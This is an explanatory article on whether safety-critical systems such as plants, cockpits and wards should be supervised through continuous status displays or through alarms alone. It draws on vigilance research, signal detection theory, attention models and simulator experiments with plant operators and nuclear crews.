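# Continuous Status Displays or Alarms Only: How Safety-Critical Systems Should Be Monitored

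## The two ways of showing a system's state

In a power station, a refinery or the cockpit of an airliner, automatic equipment does most of the controlling, and a person watches it and steps in when needed. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, call this supervisory control. Similar work now exists in hospitals, in automated vehicles and in companies that run AI agents. The designer of the supervisor's screen must choose whether to show the system's state continuously or to alert the supervisor only when a value crosses a limit. Engineers and psychologists have debated this choice since at least the early 1980s.

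### The supervisor's job

The term "supervisory control" is based on a comparison with managing people. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a manager who gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the staff's role. The human works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening where the automatic control falls short, and learning from the result. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, but lessons take much longer to reach the next plan.

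The supervisor acts intermittently, and a complex system produces more events than one person can follow at once. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted an ideal system to provide exactly the information a decision needs and to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, but these two aims favour different screen designs.

### One tank, four screens

To explain how operators deal with alarms, Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* uses the example of a tank that a pump fills from a storage vessel through a pipe with a valve. Suppose that the tank is normally half full and overflows at 100%, and that the operator has a lot of other equipment to run.

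With a continuous display, a bar in a fixed corner of the screen shows the tank's level whether or not anything is wrong. With an alarm-based display, the tank does not appear until its level passes a limit, say 90%. Then a tone sounds and a line of text appears. Managers call this approach management by exception.

If the valve sticks open, the level climbs by one percentage point a minute. The alarm sounds after forty minutes, ten minutes before the overflow. Those ten minutes are the lead time, the time between somebody noticing a problem and the problem doing harm. An operator who looks at the bar after twenty minutes and recognises that 70% is odd has a lead time of thirty minutes, but the bar makes no sound, so it gives no lead time unless somebody looks at it. Lowering the alarm limit to 60% would add half an hour of lead time, but then every ordinary fluctuation would set off the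 alarm.

Two further designs lie between these. An on-demand display shows the level only when the operator asks for it. Stanton and Baber used a strict version in *Comparing speech versus text displays for alarm handling*. Thirty psychology students ran a simulated distillery in which alarms signalled faults, but tank levels, valve positions and boiler temperature stayed hidden until a student called them up, and each value disappeared after three seconds. Real plants also keep most values off the screen, because there isn't room for them all. Stanton and Baber report that a petrochemical plant can have up to 800 pages of process displays, so an operator sees the tank's page only after thinking to check the tank.

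An overview display is an always-visible screen that summarises the state of the whole system. Stanton and Baber describe workstations with two screens for control and a third for the overview, which often also shows the alarms. Our tank would be a small bar among many on the overview screen, with an alarm at 90% and a full page of detail that the operator could open.

### Recorded, displayed, watched

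Much of the argument between the two camps comes from treating recording, displaying and watching as the same thing. A system can record the tank's level every second in a file that nobody opens, and it can display the level on a screen at all times without anyone watching it.

Moving a value from one of these states to another is an ordinary design decision. Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard* recommends turning many alarms into events that the system records for later review. Even recording values by hand does not ensure attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions the old practice of having operators keep a log so that they pay attention to a steady process, but observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

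*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes an incident in which, within a few minutes, an airliner's crew missed one continuous display and noticed another. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet and losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it level by turning the control wheel further and further to the right. The wheel was in front of both pilots, but neither noticed it turning. On a routine scan of the gauges, the flight engineer saw the level falling in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. He did not know why, but he mentioned it, and the crew found the leak. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a Boeing 727 simulator, where the flight engineer also missed the wheel, although he had read the accident report. Norman's team concluded that the wheel was a poor cue in any case.

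A continuous display does not require constant watching, and the engineer who caught the leak was not staring at his gauges. This weakens the common objection that people cannot stay attentive to such a display. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention to a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. That is strong evidence against a job that consists only of watching, but much weaker evidence against a bar that the operator glances at every few minutes while doing something else.

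Stanton, following Bainbridge, lists three ways operators discover that something is wrong: an alarm sounds, they think of something to check, or they happen to notice it while attending to another task. An alarm-only screen supports only the first. Information available on demand supports the second, but operators can notice a problem by chance only if the relevant information is already in view. The choice of design therefore depends partly on how many faults operators catch by chance.

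Stanton also cites the psychologist Neville Moray's list of reasons why people miss abnormal states. The screen may not show the variable, the signal may be weak against the noise, the operator may misread it because of what they expect, the operator may be attending to something else, or there may be too much information. Permanently displaying more variables solves only the first of these problems and can make the last one worse.

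### Situation awareness and the loop

Both camps claim to protect the operator's situation awareness. The standard definition comes from a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives its three parts as perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning and projection of their likely future status. In the tank example, the operator would perceive that the level is 70%, understand that the inlet valve has stuck, and predict that the tank will overflow in half an hour.

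The bar shows the operator the system's current state and, if the operator remembers the last reading, partly shows where it is heading, but it does not explain the cause. An alarm gives one fact at one moment. In Stanton's example, the operator hears that the pump has overheated and has to work out whether the cause is a faulty pump, an empty storage vessel, a blocked or leaking pipe, or a closed valve.

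People who control a process by hand pick up much of this knowledge as they work. A control loop compares the actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference, and a manual operator is part of that loop. Automation takes the operator out of the loop, so the operator no longer gets this knowledge and is not up to date when the automation reaches its limits and a person must take over. This is called the "out-of-the-loop" problem. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over in a hurry has no time for this.

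Bainbridge argues that operators keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions about the process, more than the raw readings. If she is right, a screen full of live values can replace only part of what a person learns by controlling the process, so it may not solve the problem.

### How alarms and displays fail

The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2, as Siemens quotes it, defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response. The required response is the most important part of this definition. A false alarm reports a condition that is absent, as when a faulty sensor reads 90% while the tank is half full. A nuisance alarm is correct but needs no action, as when the operator has filled the tank to 90% on purpose before a transfer. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin of the US National Institutes of Health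 (NIH), treats nuisance alarms as notifications that do not meet the definition of an alarm.

The positive predictive value of alarms is the share that report a real problem, and it can be very low. Stanton and Baber cite earlier work by Stanton in power generation and manufacturing, where as few as 1% of alarms were genuine and the rest were false or merely confirmed something. That figure is the bottom of the range, not an average.

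An alarm flood is a burst of more alarms than the operator can read and act on. The consultancy exida gives ten or more in ten minutes as an example. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident in a nuclear power station, at least fifty times the rate in exida's example. Alarms are therefore hardest to use during a major incident, when the operator most needs them.

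The opposite fault is silent failure, in which the system or its alarm breaks and no alarm sounds. If the float in the tank jams at 50%, the tank will overflow without an alarm. Bainbridge asks who notices when the alarm system itself is not working, and she is prepared to put "alarms on alarms" where necessary. A continuous display has the same weakness, since the jammed float produces a steady bar that looks normal. One remedy is a heartbeat, a regular visible signal that the monitoring still works, such as a time stamp that changes with every new reading. Without one, an alarm-only screen looks the same when all is well and when the alarm has failed. A heartbeat is a small continuous display, so even a design that relies on alarms has reason to keep something always in view.

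### The case for each

Norman makes the best-known case for continuous feedback. He blames accidents on automation that keeps its operators uninformed, rather than on too much automation, as critics did. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more, which left the crew no time to find the cause, and the plane dived 31,500 feet before they recovered. If the first officer had been flying instead of the autopilot, Norman suggests, he would soon have remarked that he was correcting more and more, and wondered why. Human crews keep each other informed through such remarks. Designers leave this feedback out of automatic equipment because the equipment works without it, and their task seems complete once it works. Norman wants feedback to be continual, and he gives the overuse of alarms, each with a single threshold,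 as his example of how not to inform people.

His argument supports weaker conclusions than its admirers sometimes draw from it. His evidence is three incidents, one of which involved no automation, and two thought experiments. He acknowledges that in each incident the information was available but nobody attended to it. He wants something closer to a tactful running commentary than to a wall of gauges. He admits that nobody knew how to build one when he wrote, and that too much feedback becomes nagging, like a back-seat driver's.

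Whether a permanent display reveals a fault also depends on which value it shows. Suppose the tank leaks and an automatic controller opens the inlet valve to make up the loss. The level bar will stay at 50% as the leak grows, until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. Until then, operators could detect the leak from a permanent display of the valve position, but not from one of the level.

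The case for alarms begins with operators' limited attention. An automatic threshold works as well in the eighth hour of a shift as in the first, and a sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere. Bainbridge concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities and that an alarm system with sound must do it. She adds that in a plant with many control loops, no operator could get to the right place quickly without alarms. Watching normal values also takes attention away from other work. St. John, in *Interruptions, Distractions, and Attention Management*, notes that interruptions and distractions interfere with short-term memory during planning and draw attention away from significant events. A panel that stays quiet while nothing needs doing avoids this problem, which is the idea behind the "quiet" cockpit of modern airliners. Experience does not make watching a continuous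 display more reliable, either. Stanton reports Moray's suggestion that operators who know a system well are less likely to discover an abnormal state, because they predict the values instead of reading them.

All this assumes that alarms are rare and accurate. If only one alarm in a hundred is genuine, the panel is not quiet, and every alarm that gets the operator's attention takes it from something else, as Stanton points out. It also assumes that the designer foresaw the fault and chosen a limit for it. If nobody foresaw the fault, the operator has only what is on the screen or what they think to ask for.

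### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theories of attention and detection explain why a design might fail, and they predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Sheridan and Hennessy found in 1984 that no available model could describe supervisory behaviour as a whole.

Experiments can isolate the display as the cause of a difference, since everything else stays the same. Their usual weakness is that the participants lack experience. Stanton and Baber's students faced a single unpractised emergency after a short training, whereas Sheridan and Hennessy quote an estimate that people need 100 to 400 hours of experience before they control a plant in the typical way. They thought that no organisation should base a design on laboratory results alone. High-fidelity simulators let trained crews face rare faults under controlled conditions, but scheduled faults are no longer rare,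 and Sheridan and Hennessy warn that this may change behaviour. This probably biases the results towards continuous displays, because a crew that expects trouble checks its gauges more often than a crew on an ordinary shift.

Observation of real control rooms and wards shows what people look at, which alarms they ignore and what shortcuts they take. But the observer cannot hold conditions constant, no two plants are alike, and serious faults seldom occur during an observation.

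Accident inquiries deal with those faults, and they can establish that a certain display or alarm contributed to harm. They cannot establish how often this happens, because an inquiry opens after a failure and nobody counts the shifts on which the same display or alarm helped an operator prevent one. The cases are also few and slow to analyse. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a study of decision-making in nuclear plant failures that had four major events to work with and took nearly 120 hours on each.

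Regulations and professional standards contain what experienced people were willing to require, often after an accident. They are good evidence that a design is workable, but not that it is better than the alternative, because when a rule binds a whole industry, nobody is using the alternative for comparison.

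## What theories of attention and detection predict

A person can look at only one place at a time, so an operator with many gauges has to check them in turn. *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems* (Senders, 1964) built a theory of monitoring on this limit. In this theory, the operator samples one gauge and learns nothing more about it until the next check. The value of a continuous display therefore depends on how often the operator checks each gauge compared with how often it needs checking.

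### How often a person has to look

Senders took the required rate from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a result in communications engineering about reconstructing a continuous signal from separate readings. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the frequency of its fastest component in hertz (cycles per second). An observer must look at least twice in each cycle of that component, or 2W times a second. With fewer looks, several different curves would fit the same readings.

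A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz completes its fastest swing in 20 seconds, and an operator must look at it every ten seconds to follow it. One such gauge is easy to follow, but twenty require 20 × 2 × 0.05 = 2 looks a second. If each look takes half a second, the operator has no time left to think or touch a control.

Many industrial signals are far slower. A tank whose level rises and falls at most once an hour needs a look every half hour, so a hundred such tanks need 200 looks an hour, or 100 seconds of looking. The sampling rule therefore supports continuous display when signals are slow, though it counts against it when they are fast and numerous. But the rule bases the number of looks on a signal's normal behaviour, which a fault can change. If a pipe bursts, a tank that the operator reasonably checks every half hour may empty in a minute.

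People follow the rule only roughly. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the original test, in which five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a randomly moving pointer crossed a limit. Looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 against the predicted 2. Later experiments with six dials and five high-school students gave an equally straight line, but its slope was only 0.61. By that line, the slowest dial got about 0.20 looks a second when the rule required 0.06, and the fastest got about 0.47 when the rule required 0.96. One explanation is that the students forgot where the slow pointers stood and looked at them again, which left less time for the fast ones. Another is that a person can read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the required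 rate to W, although this doesn't explain why four dials and six gave such different slopes.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line. Their students responded to only about half of the crossings, and to 31% of those on the slowest dial, although they looked at that dial more often than the rule required. A response counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, a precision that a tank operator seldom needs, so these figures look worse than they would in a control room. The uneven sampling is more relevant to practice, because it suggests that people watching a bank of displays look at the quiet ones more often than they need to and at the busy ones too rarely.

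### Expectation, value and position

A gauge's bandwidth does not reflect its purpose. An early study by Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings, and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray later objected that the pilots might have been looking at the instruments with the fastest needles, which nobody could check because the researchers had not recorded the needles' movements. Moray also doubted that people look at fixed intervals. Somebody who has just seen a needle close to its limit will probably look again sooner. Eisma and colleagues confirmed this with students, who were two to three times as likely to be looking at a pointer near its limit as at one 45 degrees away.

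A model by Jaime Carbonell added the severity of a miss. It treats the instruments as a queue for the operator's attention. Each instrument's risk combines the probability that its value has passed its limit with how serious that would be, and this risk grows with the time since the operator last looked. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

The most widely used successor is SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the probability that a person looks at an area as

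P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display and the small letters are weights. Salience (S) is how strongly an event stands out, as a flashing light does. Effort (EF) is the distance the eyes or head must travel, and it is the only term that reduces looking. Expectancy (EX) is the source's bandwidth, or how often it changes. Value (V) is the importance of each of the operator's tasks multiplied by the source's relevance to that task, summed over the tasks. In Gore and colleagues' example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to avoiding a collision and 0.1 to holding speed and heading, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The main flight display, relevant only to speed and heading, has a value of 0.08.

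The model describes routine scanning well. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their attention in a realistic simulator of an automated 747. Rare events are harder to predict and much easier to miss. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 48% of the events that were the first failure in their experiment, and 29% of later ones. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both first and later failures. An extended version of SEEV predicted the miss rates with a correlation of 0.73. Some of the missed events were warning lights, so a visual alarm evidently does not guarantee attention either.

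Under SEEV, continuous displays have a particular weakness with slow, steady drift towards a limit. Bandwidth measures departures from the expected course, so Gore and colleagues assign zero bandwidth to a value that changes at a constant rate, such as the altitude during a controlled descent. A steady drift also changes at a constant rate, so expectancy does not direct the operator's attention to it, and the designer has to rely on the other terms.

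Position is the easiest of these to change. When Eisma and colleagues placed the fastest dials in the middle of the screen, the slope of looks against bandwidth was 1.00, and when they moved them to the edges, it fell to 0.44. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), a replication of the dial experiment, found that salience and bandwidth both guide attention, and recommended making task-critical elements salient. Salience is harder to use, though, because people soon stop noticing a gauge that is bright all day. In Gore and colleagues' version of the model, salience is a property of events, and a display is salient only while it is presenting an alert, so a display that uses salience in this way is already partly an alarm.

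### The vigilance decrement

These models describe where people look, but they leave out any decline in performance over time. Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. To study the problem in the laboratory, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. They detected fewer of these jumps after the first half hour. Researchers call this decline in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

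*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that in Mackworth's studies a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling operators to "stay alert" is therefore a weak safeguard in any design that depends on unbroken watching.

Psychologists long attributed the decline to boredom, because the task demands little and arousal falls. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviewed behavioural, neural and self-report evidence and concluded that the task is demanding. People find watching effortful and report more distress and less engagement afterwards, and harder tasks make both changes larger. If boredom causes the decline, a livelier screen might help, but if effort causes it, more signals to watch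 will probably make it worse. In *Advances in vigilance research* (2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, who edited a recent collection of vigilance research, still treat the cause as an open question.

Researchers also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory describes an observer who receives noisy evidence and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some criterion. The observer can start missing signals because they have become harder to tell from the noise, which is a loss of sensitivity, or because the observer has adopted a stricter criterion, which also reduces false alarms. Two of the first studies to apply the theory to vigilance, both published in 1963, reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add that the observer may stop attending for a while, which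 produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms and so looks in the data like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Many experiments cannot separate these explanations. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that people make so few false alarms in the usual tasks that researchers cannot calculate sensitivity and criterion reliably.

Hancock (2013) raises a more basic objection in *In Search of Vigilance*, arguing that vigilance declines because people are forced to monitor something, and that psychologists have mistaken a product of their laboratory methods for a limit of the mind. A 2025 review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, counters that drivers of automated cars and people who do surveillance or military monitoring also become worse at detecting critical events over time.

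Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement, only four of them in real workplaces. Two of the four, one with wartime radar operators and one with Norwegian radiologists, showed some decline. The other two, with later radar operators and with baggage screeners, showed none. Their own study covered 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers the experts found did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. Their false alarms fell, and the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case.

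Screening found cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so rare targets and long sessions evidently don't by themselves make detection decline over time. But the screening experts set their own pace, chose their own breaks and made a decision about every case. An operator watching a steady screen makes no such decisions, and nothing in the work shows when the operator's attention has lapsed.

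Supervisors of automation who do other work between checks fall somewhere between Mackworth's observers and the radiologists. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, so people who glance at a display occasionally should show less of it than people who watch without a break.

### An alarm as a detector

Signal detection theory also applies to machines. An alarm receives noisy evidence from a sensor and sounds when the evidence passes a threshold. Its hit rate, H, is the probability that it sounds when there is a fault, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the probability that it sounds when there is none. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Only a better sensor or algorithm can raise H without raising F.

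As with the tank, a lower threshold adds lead time but causes more unnecessary alarms. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same trade-off for collision warnings in cars, where an early warning may be unnecessary because the sensor was wrong or the hazard would have gone away by itself.

H and F alone do not give the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on the base rate, p, the share of checks on which a fault is present. Real alarms make up H × p of all checks and false ones F × (1 − p), so

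PPV = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

If faults are rare, even a detector that catches 99% of them and gives a false alarm on only 1% of normal checks will produce mostly false alarms. If a fault is present in one check in 10,000, a million checks will include 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound on 1% of the other 999,900 checks, giving 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this argument about cars: collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with few false alarms will give mostly false warnings. Stanton's lowest figure for industrial alarms, about 1% genuine, matches the result for a good detector of rare faults, so it need not mean that the equipment was poor.

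Raising the hit rate to 100% would add one real alarm per million checks and leave the PPV at about 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. For half of the alarms to be real, F would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the base rate. Sounding the alarm only after two consecutive checks detect a problem would achieve this if their errors are independent. F would drop to 0.01% and H only to 98%, raising the PPV to nearly 50%, but the operator would lose one checking interval of lead time. The method fails when the errors are not independent, as when a jammed sensor gives the same wrong reading twice.

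An alarm with a low PPV can still be worth answering. If about one alarm in 100 is real, operators should answer every one as long as a missed fault does more harm than about 100 wasted responses, which is easily true for a tank of flammable liquid. The limit is the operator's time. Suppose the same detector checks 100 signals once a minute, and its errors are independent from one check to the next. It makes 6,000 checks an hour and gives about 60 false alarms, while a real fault occurs about every 100 minutes. That is ten false alarms in ten minutes, the rate exida gives as an example of an alarm flood. If each takes a minute to investigate, the operator has no more time left than the one who was trying to follow twenty fast gauges.

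### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People who hear many false alarms start to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that, because of this effect, a person and an alarm together may detect more than the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This requires a fairly high alarm threshold. If 99 of every 100 alarms are false, ignoring any particular one may be a sensible guess, but people will also ignore the real one because it sounds the same.

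False alarms damage compliance but not reliance. Compliance is acting when a warning comes on, and reliance is trusting that all is well while it stays off. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), using the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor. One pilot may comply without relying, by descending whenever the light comes on but also checking for ice when it is off, while another may rely without complying. Participants in Meyer's experiment made less than optimal use of the warnings, whether valid or not.

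In the worked example, only about one in 100 of the detector's alarms is real, but of the 989,902 checks per million that raise no alarm, only one misses a fault. The operator should therefore give each alarm little credence but trust the silence almost completely. Trusting or distrusting the alarm system as a whole would be a mistake about one or the other.

An alarm-only screen requires operators to trust, throughout every shift, that no alarm means no fault. That is reasonable while the detector works, when a fault is present on about one in a million checks with no alarm. If the detector fails silently, that rises to one in 10,000. A continuous display fed by a separate sensor lets operators check a measured value when no alarm sounds. The experiments on complacency address whether they do so. Lowering the alarm threshold to avoid misses makes the absence of an alarm more trustworthy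 but each alarm less so.

### A slow drift and a sudden failure

Two hypothetical cases show how much lead time each design can give. In both, a monitored value is normally 50, an alarm sounds at 80, and harm begins at 100. The operator also has a continuous display, glances at it every five minutes, and notices any change of five points or more.

In the slow case, the value climbs by one point a minute and the alarm sounds after 30 minutes. The change reaches five points after five minutes, and the next glance comes less than five minutes later, so the operator notices within ten minutes of the start. Harm would begin after 50 minutes, so the operator has at least 40 minutes to act, compared with 20 after the alarm.

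In the sudden case, a failure takes the value from 50 to 80 in ten seconds, and the alarm sounds at once. The operator's next glance comes on average two and a half minutes after the failure, and may come almost five minutes after it. The chance that a glance falls within the ten seconds is about 3%, so the alarm usually comes minutes earlier. Those minutes help only if the value levels off or harm takes time to develop. If the value kept rising at the same speed, it would reach 100 about seven seconds after the alarm, which is too soon for most people to diagnose anything, and the plant would need an automatic shutdown.

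The speed at which the advantage changes hands is easy to find. Let r be the speed of the drift in points a minute, D the distance from the normal value to the alarm limit, c the smallest change that the operator notices, and T the time between glances. The alarm sounds after D/r minutes. The operator notices after c/r + T minutes at the latest. The glance is certain to come first when

T < (D − c) / r

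If D = 30 and c = 5, the operator can go up to 25 minutes between glances when the drift is one point a minute, five minutes when it is five points a minute, and one minute when it is 25 points a minute.

The calculation assumes that every glance catches the drift, which the simulator studies of pilots make doubtful. If each glance has only an even chance of catching it, the chance of missing it on all five useful glances before the alarm sounds is about 3%. That figure is probably too low, because the glances are not independent. Someone who expects the value to be normal and misreads it once is likely to misread it again, and a steady drift gives little reason to look more closely. The operator also has to remember the earlier value unless the display shows it, for instance as a mark at the normal level or a line of recent readings.

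An alarm set to sound after a five-point change would be earlier than the glance in both cases, and it would be the better design if the value never moved that much in normal running. If the value often does, many of the alarms will be false or nuisance alarms, and the PPV will be low. An operator who glances at a five-point rise may know that a transfer has just started and can dismiss the change without interrupting anything. People can therefore use a more sensitive threshold than alarms can, as long as they look, because a false suspicion requires only a second look at a gauge, while a false alarm interrupts whatever the operator is doing.

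Theory thus favours neither design for all faults. The choice depends on four variables: the speed of the fault, the number of signals, the base rate and the quality of the detector. Displays suit slow faults, and alarms suit sudden ones. A large number of signals uses up the operator's time under either design, because the operator must keep checking the display or responding to false alarms, but slow signals need so few looks that one person can follow many of them. Alarms are a better choice when the detector's false-alarm rate is not much above the base rate of the fault. The base rate does not clearly favour either design. When faults are rare, most alarms are false, but people watching a display also become less ready to report anything. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, signals appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials, and when signals were rarer, people reported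 a smaller share of the real ones and made fewer false reports.

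## Simulator experiments with plant operators, pilots and anaesthetists

The lead-time calculation assumed that an operator who glances at a drifting value notices the drift, and only an experiment can show how often that happens. In a simulator, researchers can start a fault at a known moment and record whether the operator notices it before the alarm sounds. But few experiments have compared alarms alone with alarms plus a continuous display. Most compare two alarm designs or two continuous displays, so interpreting their results requires knowing what stayed on the screen in every condition.

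### Finding a fault before the alarm

The experiment that comes closest took place in 2004 at a NOVA Chemicals site in Alberta, Canada, which makes ethylene, a raw material for plastics. Two of the site's ethylene plants dated from 1979 and 1982, and their operators used a traditional style of screen. A third plant, opened in 2000, had a newer style. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes a comparison of the two styles on the site's training simulators. Ten operators used the traditional screens and eleven used the newer ones, according to *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006), which Errington also wrote.

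Both consoles had alarms and eight screens. Each screen on the traditional console showed one page at a time, which was a diagram of pipes and equipment with the current values shown as numbers. Operators had to select a value to see its history. On the newer console, the upper four screens always showed an overview of the operator's whole area, with a status page, a list of alarms and graphs of the most important variables over time. The lower four showed part of the plant at several levels of detail at once, next to two more graphs.

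Training staff at the two plants prepared matching faults. Each operator faced nine of them, with instructions to monitor the plant and respond to any upset.

| | Traditional screens | Newer screens |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found before the first alarm | 10.0% | 47.7% |
| Faults dealt with successfully | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Average time to finish | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

With alarms alone, an operator had to call up the right page at the right moment to find a fault before the first alarm. The early-detection figures therefore roughly measure what each continuous display added to the alarms. The pages of numbers added little, and the overview with graphs added almost five times as much. Even with the newer screens, operators did not find the fault before the first alarm in more than half of the trials.

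The samples are small. The percentages match 4 of 40 trials and 21 of 44, which is four trials per operator, so they probably come from only four of the nine faults. Errington and colleagues accepted an 80% confidence level instead of the usual 95%. The difference in finishing time would have passed the stricter test too, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand by their figures. They report no such test for early detection.

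A more serious problem is that the groups differed in more than the continuous display. Operators used the screens of their own plant, so the groups also differed in the plant they knew and the training they had received. The researchers tested the operators' plant knowledge and recorded their experience, and Chemical Processing describes the groups as equally skilled. But Errington and colleagues do not report whether the two plants had the same alarm limits, and operators have more time to notice a problem before the alarm if their plant's alarms sound later. The newer screens also reserved colour for abnormal conditions, opened related pages automatically and could run a program that detects unusual events, and any of these features may have helped.

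The sponsors also had an interest in the result. NOVA paid for the study together with the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group led by the control-system maker Honeywell. The consortium had developed the approach behind the newer screens. The study team estimated that such screens could save the plant about $800,000 a year, according to Chemical Processing.

The direction of the result is still plausible, because a graph shows earlier readings that an operator looking at a page of numbers would have to remember. The size of the effect is much less certain, partly because the operators knew that faults were coming.

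### Crews that coped with every alarm design

A nuclear experiment kept the continuous displays much the same and varied the alarms instead. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, published in 2000 for the US nuclear regulator, describes how six two-person crews from the Loviisa power station in Finland ran a full simulator at Halden in Norway. The operators averaged about ten years of control-room experience. Each crew completed sixteen trials, one simple and one complex scenario for each of eight alarm designs.

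The designs used three formats. One showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles across eight screens. A tile is a small labelled panel that stays in the same place and lights up when its alarm is active. The mixed format had tiles for only the most important alarms, next to a list of messages. The integrated format also had a list, but showed the important alarms inside process diagrams.

The researchers also varied how many alarms reached the crew. Removing nuisance alarms roughly halved the number. Also removing redundant alarms, such as "low flow" after "pump trip", cut it to about a quarter. Alarms removed from the main display either went to a separate low-priority list or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them.

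To measure performance, the researchers compared the state of the plant with the best achievable result, and an expert checked the crew's actions against a list prepared in advance. The screens went blank three times in each scenario, and each time the operators answered questions about what the plant had been doing, was doing and would do next. They also rated their workload.

Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The alarm design had no significant effect on the state of the plant and a few modest effects on the other measures, many of which depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers counted a result as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. Because they ran many tests at that level, some of the effects are probably accidental, and they were cautious about isolated ones.

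Brookhaven National Laboratory attributes the small differences to good alarm designs, plentiful other information in the control room, and operators who changed how they gathered information to suit each design. Two overview displays of the process stayed on in every condition, so a crew that found the alarms awkward could use those instead. This fits the argument for continuous displays but doesn't test it, because no crew worked without the overview. No crew had to rely on a message list alone either, because the researchers had ruled out that design based on earlier studies. With only six crews, all of which succeeded, the experiment could hardly have shown that one design was safer than another.

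The operators' opinions of the formats differed more than their performance with them. Eight of the twelve preferred the mixed format, and six ranked the full wall of tiles last. They liked having the key alarms in fixed places, where they could recognise them by position without reading them. When many alarms came in, they stopped using the message list and were reluctant to scroll through it, but they went back to it later in a disturbance to see the order of events. They wanted as many unnecessary alarms as possible removed but still available to look up.

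A tile is itself a simple continuous display, since a dark tile shows at a glance that its alarm is not active. So most of these operators in effect preferred a small continuous display of important alarms, with details on demand.

Brookhaven reviews earlier experiments that give some support to this preference. In a 1984 study, 24 chemical-plant trainees performed worse when alarms appeared as a sequence of text messages than when the alarms appeared side by side, and the gap widened when there were many alarms. In a 1992 study by the US power industry's Electric Power Research Institute, 15 licensed operators got information faster from conventional alarm tiles than from alarms on a computer screen.

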